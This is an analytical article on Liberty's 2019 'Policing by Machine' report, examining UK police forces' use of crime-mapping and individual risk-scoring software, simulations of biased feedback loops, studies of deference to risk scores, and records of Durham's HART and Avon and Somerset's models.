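# "Policing by Machine": Liberty's 2019 report on predictive policing in the UK

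## The report and its survey of police forces

In February 2019 the British civil liberties group Liberty published *Policing by Machine*, a report on predictive policing in the United Kingdom. Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to estimate where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it. Hannah Couchman, an advocacy and policy officer at Liberty, wrote the report from the results of 90 freedom of information requests. One widely repeated finding was that at least 14 police forces were using, had used or planned to use crime-prediction programs.

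In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Liberty (2021) described itself as an independent membership organisation of campaigners, lawyers and policy experts. Liberty wanted the practice stopped, which is a reason to look closely at how it counted 14 forces. The report's web page, Liberty's *Policing by machine* (2019), is dated 1 February. The Guardian's *UK police use of computer programs to predict crime sparks discrimination warning* (2019) appeared on 3 February, and Liberty issued its press release on 4 February.

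"Policing by Machine" covers two types of software. Predictive mapping programs use records of past crime to identify places where more crime is likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. Individual risk assessment programs score how likely a person is to offend, become a victim or go missing. Some forces used both types.

Couchman's main criticism, according to the press release (Liberty, 2019), was that biased policing has made police records a misleading picture of crime, and programs that run on those records send officers back to areas they already over-police. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem, because a postcode can act as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about race. Many of the programs are also black boxes, meaning that neither the people who use them nor the people they affect can inspect or explain how they reach their results. Couchman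 considered human oversight a weak safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one should question it. The Law Gazette quoted the report's example of an officer who hesitates to overrule a high-risk score in case the person goes on to commit a crime. Liberty added that the programs reduce privacy, and it called on forces to stop using both types.

### Ninety requests

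Police forces published little about these programs before 2019. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar, searched Kent Police's website for PredPol, the commercial mapping program the force was using, and got no results, although newspapers had already covered it. Liberty instead used freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are written requests for recorded information. A UK public body must answer them, normally within 20 working days, unless an exemption applies. Oswald and Grace had used the same method two years earlier for *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis* (2016), sending every UK force a standard set of questions, partly because searching each force's website was impractical and partly because identical questions make the answers easier to compare.

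Liberty says that it sent requests to every police force in the UK in 2018, but according to The Justice Gap's *One in three police forces using predictive policing techniques*, they went to the 43 forces of England and Wales. The UK has 45 territorial forces, those 43 plus one each for Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025). Liberty is the better authority on its own requests, and the total of 90 would fit two requests to each of 45 forces, though that is only a guess. The discrepancy makes little difference, because every force that Liberty named is in England or Wales, and 14 is a little under a third of either total.

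The report's headline sentence covered forces that were using predictive programs, forces that had used them before, and forces "engaged in relevant research or trials". Liberty's web summary replaces the last group with forces "planning to use" them. Under either wording, a force that tried a program for some months and gave it up counted the same as one still scoring people in its custody suites.

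### The fourteen entries

The table below lists the forces Liberty named, with what is known of each one's status. The details come from Liberty's press release and four other sources. The BBC's *Crime prediction software 'adopted by 14 UK police forces'* includes replies from some of the forces. Silicon UK's *Police Seek 'Balance' In Use Of AI To Predict Crime* sorts the forces by type of program. Michael Cross wrote a sceptical comment piece on the report for the Law Society Gazette. Jameela's *FOI requests reveal which police forces use crime prediction software* (2021) reports the explanations some forces later gave to the news site The Canary.

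| Force | Type of program | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Avon and Somerset | Mapping and individual | In use; the force had invited journalists to see it |
| Cheshire | Mapping | Trial from January to November 2015, then dropped |
| Durham | Individual (HART) | In use since 2016 |
| Dyfed-Powys | Mapping | Not specified |
| Greater Manchester | Mapping | In use, according to the BBC |
| Kent | Mapping (PredPol) | Introduced in 2013; contract not renewed in 2018 |
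| Lancashire | Mapping | Not specified |
| Merseyside | Mapping | Not specified |
| Metropolitan Police | Mapping | Not specified |
| Norfolk | Tool for deciding whether to investigate a burglary | On trial |
| Northamptonshire | Mapping | Not specified |
| Warwickshire and West Mercia | Mapping | Joint project; Warwickshire later called its part brief |
| West Midlands | Mapping and individual | Mapping in use; individual project experimental, according to Cross |
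| West Yorkshire | Mapping | Pilot to identify "areas of vulnerability" |

The total of 14 forces has to be pieced together from several sources. Liberty's press release has 12 entries under mapping and three under individual risk assessment: Avon and Somerset, Durham, and West Midlands. Avon and Somerset and West Midlands are on both lists, which leaves 13 different entries. The fourteenth is Norfolk, which is absent from the press release but named by the BBC. Silicon UK puts it with the mapping forces. It is an odd fit there because Norfolk was testing a system for judging whether officers should investigate a burglary, which doesn't forecast where a crime will happen or who will commit it. Warwickshire and West Mercia share one entry. They worked in an alliance and had also sent a single joint reply to Oswald and Grace in 2016. Counting them separately would bring the total to 15.

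Cheshire and Kent almost immediately told the BBC, which had contacted every force on the list, that they had already stopped. Neither reply contradicts the headline sentence, which covers past use, and Kent confirmed to Jameela in 2021 that the account of its PredPol contract was correct. But the replies limit what anyone can conclude from the number. Excluding Cheshire and Kent leaves 12 possible users in February 2019, and also excluding Norfolk, whose tool meets neither definition, leaves 11. For about half of those, Liberty's press list doesn't specify whether the force was using a mapping program, had used one or was only planning to.

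Cross criticised the discrepancy between the headline sentence and the report's opening words, which say in the present tense that British forces "are using" software to predict when and where crime will happen, and "even who will commit it". He objected that only three of the projects predicted individuals' behaviour and that at least two of these, in Durham and West Midlands, were purely experimental. The rest, he wrote, were crime maps of varying sophistication, the simplest being an ordinary use of the commercial program MapInfo in West Midlands.

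Cross's figure of three is right, and Liberty's press release names the same three forces, so the disagreement is about emphasis. Cross has a point there, because the opening sentence gives little hint that most entries concerned maps, or that one of them was a trial that had ended more than three years before. His word "experimental" is more doubtful. Durham's spokesperson told reporters that HART, the force's tool for scoring arrested people's risk of reoffending, gave custody officers "a clear indication" of who was more at risk, so even if it was an experiment, it was being used on real people.

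Several forces on the mapping list, including the Metropolitan Police, Greater Manchester and Merseyside, had also joined the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office-funded project led by West Midlands Police. The BBC reported that the project aimed to calculate a risk score for individuals. It was still a proof of concept, but Liberty counted plans, so these forces could have been added to the three on the individual list.

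It is harder to decide which crime maps count as predictive policing. Cross thought that few people would object to police mapping where the public needs them, and that the controversy was about using the data to decide future deployments. Liberty defines a mapping program as software that finds hot spots in past crime data, to which officers then go. That definition covers both a sophisticated forecasting model and a shaded map of last month's burglaries, provided that somebody plans patrols from it. Whether 14 is a high or low count depends on whether such simple maps should be included.

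Others reported the figure less precisely than Couchman had. The Justice Gap wrote that one in three forces "are using" predictive techniques, which was untrue of Kent and Cheshire. The Law Gazette made the opposite error. It reported that the 14 forces were testing or developing machine-learning systems, although Durham had been using HART since 2016 and Liberty had said only that some of the programs could learn. In 2021 Liberty itself told Parliament that 14 forces "had already rolled out" the technology or were planning to, which is a poor description of a ten-month trial that had been abandoned.

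### Later counts

In 2021 The Canary sent its own FOI requests, asking forces whether they used data-driven techniques, what software they had and what it cost. Jameela reported relevant answers from five forces. West Yorkshire used Patrol-Wise, a Home Office-funded system from University College London that sends analysed crime data to officers' handheld devices. West Midlands had models for serious violence and knife crime, and another that estimated the chance that a person would move from low or medium harm to high harm. Avon and Somerset reported predictive analytics and risk models, Hampshire used a commercial forecasting product, and Humberside was testing an algorithm but gave no details.

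Another 22 forces replied that they did not use predictive policing or held no information on it. Six of them had been on Liberty's list: Cheshire, Kent, Lancashire, the Metropolitan Police, Warwickshire and West Mercia. When The Canary asked about the mismatch, Cheshire, Kent and Warwickshire said they had used it in the past. Liberty's count is therefore better read as a record of forces that had used predictive policing at some point than as a list of current users. The Canary's article gives no explanation from the other three. Durham, Dyfed-Powys, Greater Manchester, Merseyside, Norfolk and Northamptonshire do not appear among the forces that confirmed or denied use, and some forces had not answered by publication.

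*Automated Racism*, published by Amnesty International UK in 2025, gives much higher figures than Liberty's report. It found that at least 33 forces, almost three-quarters of the UK total, had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used geographic tools and 11 had used tools aimed at individuals. Liberty had counted 14 forces, three of them with tools aimed at individuals. Some of the difference probably reflects new activity, since West Midlands began predicting knife crime in 2021 and serious violence in 2022 with money from a Home Office programme for hotspot policing. But Amnesty also counted more kinds of system. It included "profiling" and "risk prediction" along with crime prediction, and its report covers Greater Manchester's gang database, where, according to Amnesty, officers' suspicion or perception can be enough to put a person on file. Essex is on Amnesty's list but was not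 on Liberty's, and it is unclear from the totals whether the force took up prediction in the years between or was already doing something in 2018 that Liberty's questions missed.

The most recent figure counts AI tools across the criminal justice system of England and Wales, rather than police forces. It comes from Probable Futures, a university research project that published an interactive map of these tools in June 2026 with an 88-page report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (2026). Northumbria University, which leads the project, gave the total as 70 tools, of which 27 were live and around 34 were at trial or pilot stage. They include software for drafting witness statements, transcribing, redacting documents and recognising faces. Crime prediction accounts for a small part of the total. The map includes only tools that learn from data, which excludes the ordinary hotspot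 maps that could put a force on Liberty's list. The sources also differ from Liberty's. In the project's interim report, Taka and colleagues described a search of public material supplemented by 16 interviews, some with officers from seven forces, and warned that the map was not exhaustive. Within weeks of the map's publication, Anna Cardoso's *Police use of AI* (2026), on Liberty's website, referred to "over 70 AI tools in use". Fewer than half of the 70 were live, so a count that included trials and plans had again been reported as a count of tools in use.

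In 2016, before Liberty's survey, Oswald and Grace received 43 responses covering 45 forces, six of which reported some algorithmic analysis of intelligence. In date order, the counts are 6, 14, 5, 33 and 70, but they can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The first is a number of replies, one of them from two forces, and the last is a number of tools. The surveys also identified different forces. Of the six positive responses in 2016, only those from Avon and Somerset and from Warwickshire and West Mercia match entries on Liberty's list. The other four, from Devon and Cornwall, Humberside, North Yorkshire and the Police Service of Northern Ireland, are missing from Liberty's report. The totals also depend on the period covered. A count of current use can fall from one year to the next as forces end trials or let contracts lapse, whereas a thorough count that includes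 past use can only rise.

Kent's police force had PredPol from 2013 to 2018, and Oswald and Grace mention this in their own article, yet Kent is not among their six positive responses. Perhaps it did not reply, or perhaps it answered no because the question asked about the analysis of "intelligence" and PredPol works from recorded crime. Oswald and Grace warned that forces would interpret their terms differently, and noted that some had invoked exemptions for policing or national security. The replies also varied in detail. One ran to 1,068 words, while another, from a large "lead" force, had 47.

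A positive FOI answer is still good evidence, because it is a public body's statement, under a legal duty, about its own software. It often supplies a product name or a date that outsiders could not otherwise get. A negative answer is much weaker evidence. The Metropolitan Police was among the forces that told The Canary in 2021 that they did not use predictive policing or held no information on it, but Amnesty International UK reports that a mapping method called risk terrain influenced the force's work in Lambeth and Southwark from September 2020. Either the reply was incomplete or the force did not regard the method as predictive policing. Liberty's count of 14 forces that had used, tried or planned to use predictive policing is therefore best read as a minimum.

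A list of programs also cannot show how often officers opened the map, whether they went where it pointed, or what happened to the people they met there. Answering those questions requires patrol records, stop-and-search data and tests of the models. The list itself could come from a better source than campaigners' letters. According to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*, Police.AI, which the government created in 2026 to test AI tools and help spread them across forces, has committed to a public register of how forces use AI, with a first version expected that autumn.

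## Simulations and experiments on biased data and deference to algorithms

Liberty claims that mapping programs send officers back to over-policed areas, meaning areas where the level of policing is out of proportion to the crime that actually exists. The claim rests on the fact that police databases hold both the incidents that victims report and those that officers come across, and officers come across more where they patrol more. Privacy International's *Predictive Policing* (2019), an explainer produced with Liberty, calls the result a feedback loop.

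There is good evidence that police attention in the UK is uneven. Big Brother Watch, another civil liberties group, told Parliament in *Written evidence (NTL0037)* that black men were more than three times as likely to be arrested as white men. King's College London's *King's leads analysis of largest-ever Stop and Search research to improve practices* (March 2026) describes an analysis of 150,000 searches in London, which found that officers stopped black Londoners at a disproportionate rate and recorded vaguer grounds for doing so. The researchers identified 24 wards where the disparity was most acute. These findings support Liberty's premise, but they don't show what happens when a forecasting program uses the resulting records.

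### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a program ranks areas by their recorded crime and commanders send patrols to the areas at the top. Officers there notice and log offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The program then uses the larger total to rank the same areas higher still. Once running, the loop can continue without anyone acting from prejudice, and the initial gap between areas could even come from chance.

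Suppose two areas, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in Northside and 40 in Southside because they used to patrol Northside more. Patrols now find 100 new incidents. If commanders split the patrols according to past records, officers find 60 of these in Northside and 40 in Southside, so Northside's share of all records stays at 60% (120 of 200). If commanders send every patrol to Northside, officers find all 100 there, and its share rises to 80% (160 of 200). But if victims in each area also report 100 crimes, sending every patrol to Northside raises its share only to 65% (260 of 400).

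Further rounds widen these differences. If every patrol goes to Northside and victims report nothing, Northside's share of the records climbs towards 100%. If victims do report crimes, its share levels off at two-thirds, because 200 of every 300 new records come from Northside. If commanders instead split patrols according to past records and victims report equally from both areas, Northside's share falls to 55% after one round and eventually to 50%. Whether the old bias persists, grows or stays within limits depends on how commanders allocate patrols and where the records come from.

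### Oakland and the runaway model

The best-known simulation used drug crime, which victims seldom report. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, without police data. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

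Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, Kent's former program, on Oakland's drug crime records for each day of 2011. The algorithm borrows from earthquake models, in which one shock makes others more likely nearby. It estimates the crime rate λ in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a boost for every earlier recorded crime, at time tᵢ. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω determines how fast it fades. The formula does not include race, but the program would still have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal.

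That disparity came from the records alone, without feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places widened. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size in a real city.

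Critics objected that nobody was policing Oakland this way. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* called the study a hypothetical model, and The Markup (2021) noted that it did not involve actual predictions. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answered the complaint that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum had chosen drugs because health surveys offered an outside check on police data, and argued that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* pointed in reply to Cathy O'Neil's account of Kent, where PredPol forecast nuisance crimes and kept suggesting the same locations. That is weak evidence of a loop, since real nuisance also often recurs in the same places. The critics are right that drug crime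 is close to a worst case for the method.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out the long-term effect of the feedback loop mathematically. They represented the police record as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

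When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends on the starting numbers. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the share averages 60%, as in the Northside example, though a single run can settle several points higher or lower. Police therefore can't learn from the records that the crime rates are equal. Splitting patrols in proportion to past records preserves the initial bias on average in this case, but it can have a more extreme effect when crime rates differ even slightly. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually patrols only the 11% area. The small difference compounds, as it would between two savings accounts with different interest rates, until nearly all the balls are of one color.

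This can take a very long time, however. If both piles start equal and no ball ever leaves the urn, the other area's pile has to grow more than three-billion-fold before the 11% area holds 90% of the balls. Ensign and colleagues' simulations used bigger differences in crime and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate PredPol's reliance on recent data. They took the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but within 1,000 simulated days all of them were going there. When reported and discovered incidents counted equally, the error shrank but did not disappear.

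Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If one area gets 90% of patrols and another gets 10%, analysts discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. In the simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol back towards the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that the correction might fail if officers' discoveries or residents' reports don't track actual crime.

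### Arrests in Los Angeles

A field experiment gave a more favourable result. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time to spare. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which had picked them. The comparison covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

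The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attributed this to the higher crime there, since arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill. But if extra patrols had added incidents to the record, dividing arrests by recorded crime would hide part of the effect that Liberty worries about.

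The experiment tested a narrower question than Liberty's. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that, because it compared an algorithm with human analysts, it could not show whether arrests were already biased under both. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests made up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. Because algorithm and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, the design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months.

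The trial's forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and used crimes reported to the police, the kind of record that limited the bias in the Northside example. Brantingham and colleagues were pessimistic about forecasts built on arrests or on offences that officers have more discretion to pursue. Their result is compatible with the Oakland simulation because the trial covered crimes that victims usually report, while the simulation covered a crime that police mostly have to look for.

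### British data and a newer American test

The closest British counterpart is a University of Southampton simulation. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and let a PredPol-style model direct the police. They assumed that police would ordinarily record 30% of crimes, a rate based on the Crime Survey for England and Wales, and a higher share wherever the model sent them. Signs of a feedback loop appeared by day 10. By day 48 the cells had separated into heavily policed and neglected groups, although crime was still random. When patrols no longer affected the records, the model correctly found no hotspots. The cells also did not separate when police ordinarily recorded a high share of crimes and patrols added little to it.

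Chapman and colleagues then tried more realistic data, with inconclusive results. They called the data "Kent-like", but the crime profile came from Hackney, a London borough. With so few crimes a day, the feedback loop was weaker, but recorded crime also bore little relation to true crime, and the predictive model did not converge with the one that supplied the starting data. They also tried to repeat Oakland's comparison of police and health data using National Health Service figures on drug misuse. At a high level, the police and health rates were similar in Britain, unlike in Oakland. Hospital catchments and police areas did not match well enough for a local comparison, so it remains unclear whether British drug records are as lopsided as Oakland's.

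More recent British work has discussed the risk without measuring it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) uses West Midlands Police's knife crime model as an example of hotspot prediction, and identifies feedback as a greater danger for offences that officers discover, for instance through stop and search. Knife crime records include stabbings, which usually come to light without a patrol, and knife carrying, which police often discover only by searching someone.

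*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), which simulated policing in Baltimore, is the main revision to the earlier results. It compared PredPol with two simpler hotspot maps, one based on a month of records and the other on at least a year. The study simulated 300 days of patrols under eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the public reported crimes. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven scenarios, and in six it had the smallest gap between black and white neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer one.

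With records of aggravated assault, PredPol shifted patrols towards black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it mostly shifted them towards white ones. This suggests that the loop does not always move police towards minorities. It also complicates Liberty's remedy, because a force that replaced PredPol with an ordinary hotspot map could keep the loop and start with patrols distributed less evenly.

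The Baltimore results depend on some generous assumptions. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as all crime, ignored any deterrent effect of patrols and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. The last assumption matters because victims' reports are also biased if some communities avoid calling the police. In an earlier simulation of Bogotá, which Semsar and colleagues summarise, Akpinar and colleagues found that a model trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported less. Using reports from the public does still weaken the feedback loop between patrols and crime records.

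### Deference to risk scores

The simulations assume that patrols go where the program sends them, and Chapman and colleagues explicitly excluded human intuition. In Liberty's view, automation bias will often lead officers to follow individual risk scores almost as closely in practice. In a passage that the Law Gazette quoted, Liberty attributed this to officers' fear of being held responsible if they overrule a "high risk" score and the person then offends. An officer who follows the score runs little risk, because someone wrongly treated as dangerous may never get the chance to prove it wrong. If Liberty is right, officers should find it easier to raise a low score than to lower a high one.

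Controlled experiments show that people respond to algorithms' scores, though not uniformly. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online participants in the United States to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, so they had not simply copied it. They also used the scores selectively, which raised their risk predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

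Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) found a similar pattern among professionals in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. They gave 340 American judges a hypothetical case, varying whether the defendant was poor or better off and whether the file contained a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Simple deference can't explain this, because the same information moved decisions in opposite directions. The result is hardly reassuring for Liberty, because human judgement altered the effect of the score by adding a bias instead of removing one.

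Field data are harder to interpret. Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms* reports that, until June 2017, the New York office of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that about 47% of "low risk" detainees should be released while they waited for their cases. Over the next two years the figure was 3%. Staff may have been deferring to the software, but an instruction from above to detain more people could have produced the same fall.

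These American results apply only partly to British policing. The participants in Green and Chen's online experiment had no career at stake, so the experiment leaves out the fear of blame on which Liberty's argument depends and could understate deference. But a British custody officer can meet the suspect and may have information that the program lacks, which gives the officer more grounds to disagree.

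There is little direct British evidence on how predictive scores affect officers' decisions. In *To police the future, from data to deployment*, Allen (2026) identified a lack of research on how Western police forces put predictive systems into practice. Allen interviewed eleven police staff and academics in England and analysed 76 meeting records from West Midlands Police's ethics committee. Such material can show how a force debates its tools, but measuring how far a score changes an officer's decision would require comparable officers to judge the same cases with and without the score.

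## Records of the systems in use: Durham, Avon and Somerset, West Midlands and Kent

Durham Constabulary has come closest to comparing officers' judgement with a program's. Whenever the force ran the initial version of HART, its tool for predicting reoffending, custody officers also had to make their own prediction. For other forces, there are performance data, ethics committee minutes and replies to freedom of information requests. These records allow a partial check of Liberty's claims about bias and opacity in the programs it named, and about officers' deference to them.

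### How HART scored people

Statisticians at the University of Cambridge developed HART with the force to help select people for Checkpoint, a programme that offers help with problems such as addiction or homelessness instead of prosecution. Those who complete it avoid a criminal conviction. According to WIRED's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, only people in the moderate-risk band could join, so people rated low or high risk were ineligible.

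HART was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in this case 509. Each tree applied a series of tests to a person's data, such as whether they were under a certain age, and ended in a vote for low, moderate or high risk over the next two years. The band with the most votes became the forecast. WIRED describes a 24-year-old man with a violent record who received 414 votes for high risk, 87 for moderate and 8 for low, and was later convicted of murder.

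*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that the developers built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. The model used 34 items of data, and Big Brother Watch counted 29 of them as criminal history. The other five were the number of police intelligence reports about the person, their age, their gender and two items derived from their postcode.

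One of the postcode items came from Mosaic, a marketing product from the data company Experian that sorts households into types. The types included "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". Experian's profile of another, "Crowded Kaleidoscope", gave Abdi and Asha as typical names. Big Brother Watch found that Durham had paid Experian £45,913, including £25,913 for this information.

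Durham kept race out of HART but bought a classification, Mosaic, that partly encoded it, which is a clear example of a proxy. However, HART used only the 28 Mosaic codes most common in County Durham, and it is unclear whether "Asian Heritage" was among them. The link with poverty is harder to dispute. Oswald and colleagues acknowledged in a 2017 draft of their article that postcodes could be related to "community deprivation", and by 2018 the force was removing the other postcode item, the first part of the postcode.

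HART was also a black box. It contained more than 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues thought people would need a huge amount of time to understand them even if the force published them all. Durham refused to release the code but offered to show it to a regulator. However, outsiders do not need to follow every step of a program to find out how often it is wrong.

### HART's accuracy and the officers who used it

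The developers designed HART to overestimate risk. They accepted more "cautious errors", in which a person's score is too high, to have fewer "dangerous errors", in which a high-risk person gets a low score. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a value judgement built into the model. Anyone wrongly placed in the high band by a cautious error lost the chance of Checkpoint.

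A validation study ran HART on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013 and compared its forecasts with what happened over the next two years. HART assigned the right band in 62.8% of cases, down from the 68.5% its developers had estimated when they built it. It put 52.7% of the people whose outcome was high risk in the high band (its recall for that band), down from 72.6%. Even with its built-in caution, it put almost half of them in a lower band.

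In a second test, of people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. A random guess among HART's three bands would be right only a third of the time, so *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, is unfair to compare HART's accuracy to flipping a coin. The officers are a better comparison, and HART was only slightly more accurate than they were. Its accuracy had also dropped nine percentage points since the 2013 validation, perhaps because the data behind it were by then four to nine years old.

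Some news reports gave more favourable figures. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that HART's high-risk predictions in the 2013 test were right 88% of the time. Thompson reported that HART correctly identified 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, against 81.2% for officers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others. Oswald and colleagues found that officers generally avoided high-risk predictions, so they could hardly have identified four-fifths of serious reoffenders. The percentages probably measure something other than what the news reports said.

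In their own predictions, officers chose the moderate band 61.4% of the time and agreed with HART in only 55.5% of cases. Sheena Urwin, who led the project at Durham and co-wrote the article with Oswald, told MPs in December 2017 that officers did "go against the algorithmic forecast", but could not say how often. This is some evidence that officers did not routinely copy HART, but it is limited because an officer could record a different prediction for the researchers and still follow HART when deciding what to do with the suspect.

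Durham replied to Liberty in 2019 that an experienced custody officer made every decision and that HART helped the force give people "more support to turn away from crime", Silicon UK reported. Its chief constable, Michael Barton, added that the program could be free of the "inherent biases" of human sergeants. Figures that Fair Trials obtained partly back the force's claim about giving people more support. HART assessed 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times, giving 12,262 moderate scores, 7,111 low and 3,292 high. (The three bands add up to 400 more than the total, so at least one figure is wrong.) More than half of the scores were moderate, which made a person eligible for Checkpoint, while about one in seven was high, which made a person ineligible.

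Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson. Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give 2021, but Thompson's date is more specific, and Thompson also reports the force's reasons. Durham cited the resources it needed to keep refining and refreshing the model under proper ethical and legal oversight. It did not cite bias or inaccuracy, although HART's falling accuracy shows why such a model needs regular refreshing.

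### Avon and Somerset's performance data

Avon and Somerset Police also tried to prevent bias by leaving data out. In 2019 it told the BBC that its data did not include "ethnicity, gender, address location or demographics". The force says on its *Data science* web page that it uses no protected characteristics, the traits covered by equality law. It also says that it once bought data from ACORN, a product similar to Mosaic, for "predictive analytics" but never used it in "data science". It does not explain the difference between the two terms.

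In June 2026, the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the force's models. Liberty is the newsroom's parent organisation, had some early involvement in a potential legal challenge to the program, and supports litigation by John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol. The investigation is therefore not independent of Liberty's campaign, but its main evidence is the force's own data, which the reporters gave to an outside auditing firm, Eticas.

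Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* that the force had created at least 23 models. It released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of them, covering 2017 to 2024. The force says on its web page that it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013, so no outsider has tested most of them.

Eticas found that most of the 13 models had low precision, meaning that many of the people flagged did not belong to the group the model was meant to predict. One model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years, or more than nine wrong flags for every right one. That could still be better than chance, because very few people commit burglary, but such a flag would be a poor reason to visit someone's home.

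The force says it never deployed the burglary model. A spokesperson said an automated audit kept producing scores from an old file that nobody had deleted. This is possible and would explain some odd results. But The Bristol Cable's *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people* (2020), an opinion piece, listed burglary among the offences for which the force was already scoring known offenders. Without records of who saw the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the force deployed the model.

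There is no such dispute about the model behind the Offender Management App, which the force designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. Audit data from July 2025 give it a recall of about one in three and a precision of about three in four. The two measures are

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all people who offend

Suppose the model scores 1,000 people, of whom 300 go on to offend. With a recall of one third, it correctly flags 100 of them and misses 200. With a precision of three quarters, it flags about 133 people in total, so about 33 of those flagged do not offend. The force could flag more of the 200 by lowering the score at which the model flags someone, but it would usually also flag more people wrongly.

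Even these figures cover only recorded offences. If officers watch flagged people more closely, they will detect more of their offences, which makes the model look more precise than it is.

The data also seem inconsistent with a statement on the force's web page that none of its analytics "assess the likelihood for an individual to commit a crime". A risk score need not be a probability, but the force was checking this score against who offended.

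### The force's check for bias

When the reporters asked about bias, Avon and Somerset sent a screenshot of a "bias check app". The app compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and showed "no significant difference between the two". Eticas replied that monitoring ethnicity is not the same as testing for discriminatory outcomes, and called the lack of detailed tests by ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status "a significant omission".

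Eticas is right, because groups with the same average score can have very different error rates. Suppose a model gives two groups the same average score and flags 20 people in each. If 15 of those flagged in the first group offend but only five in the second, a flagged person in the second group is three times as likely to have been flagged wrongly. The screenshot would not show this difference. Combining everyone who is not white into one group could also hide a difference between, say, black and Asian residents.

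A better test would compare precision and recall for each group, though it would not produce a simple pass or fail. Kent and colleagues explain that if groups reoffend at different recorded rates, a score generally cannot both indicate the same level of risk in each group and produce equal rates of false alarms and misses. The force would have to decide which kind of equality mattered more, and nothing it has published shows that it considered this.

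### Bristol's child-exploitation models

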